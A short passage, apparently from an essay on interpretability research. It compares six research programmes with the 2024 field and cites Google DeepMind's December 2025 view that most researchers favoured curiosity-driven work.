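Compared with the field in 2024, the six programmes look more like the portfolio Potts wanted. But the survey classifies research without counting researchers, so it doesn't show how evenly they are spread across the programmes. In December 2025, Google DeepMind thought most of the field still preferred curiosity-driven research, and found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on complete reverse engineering.
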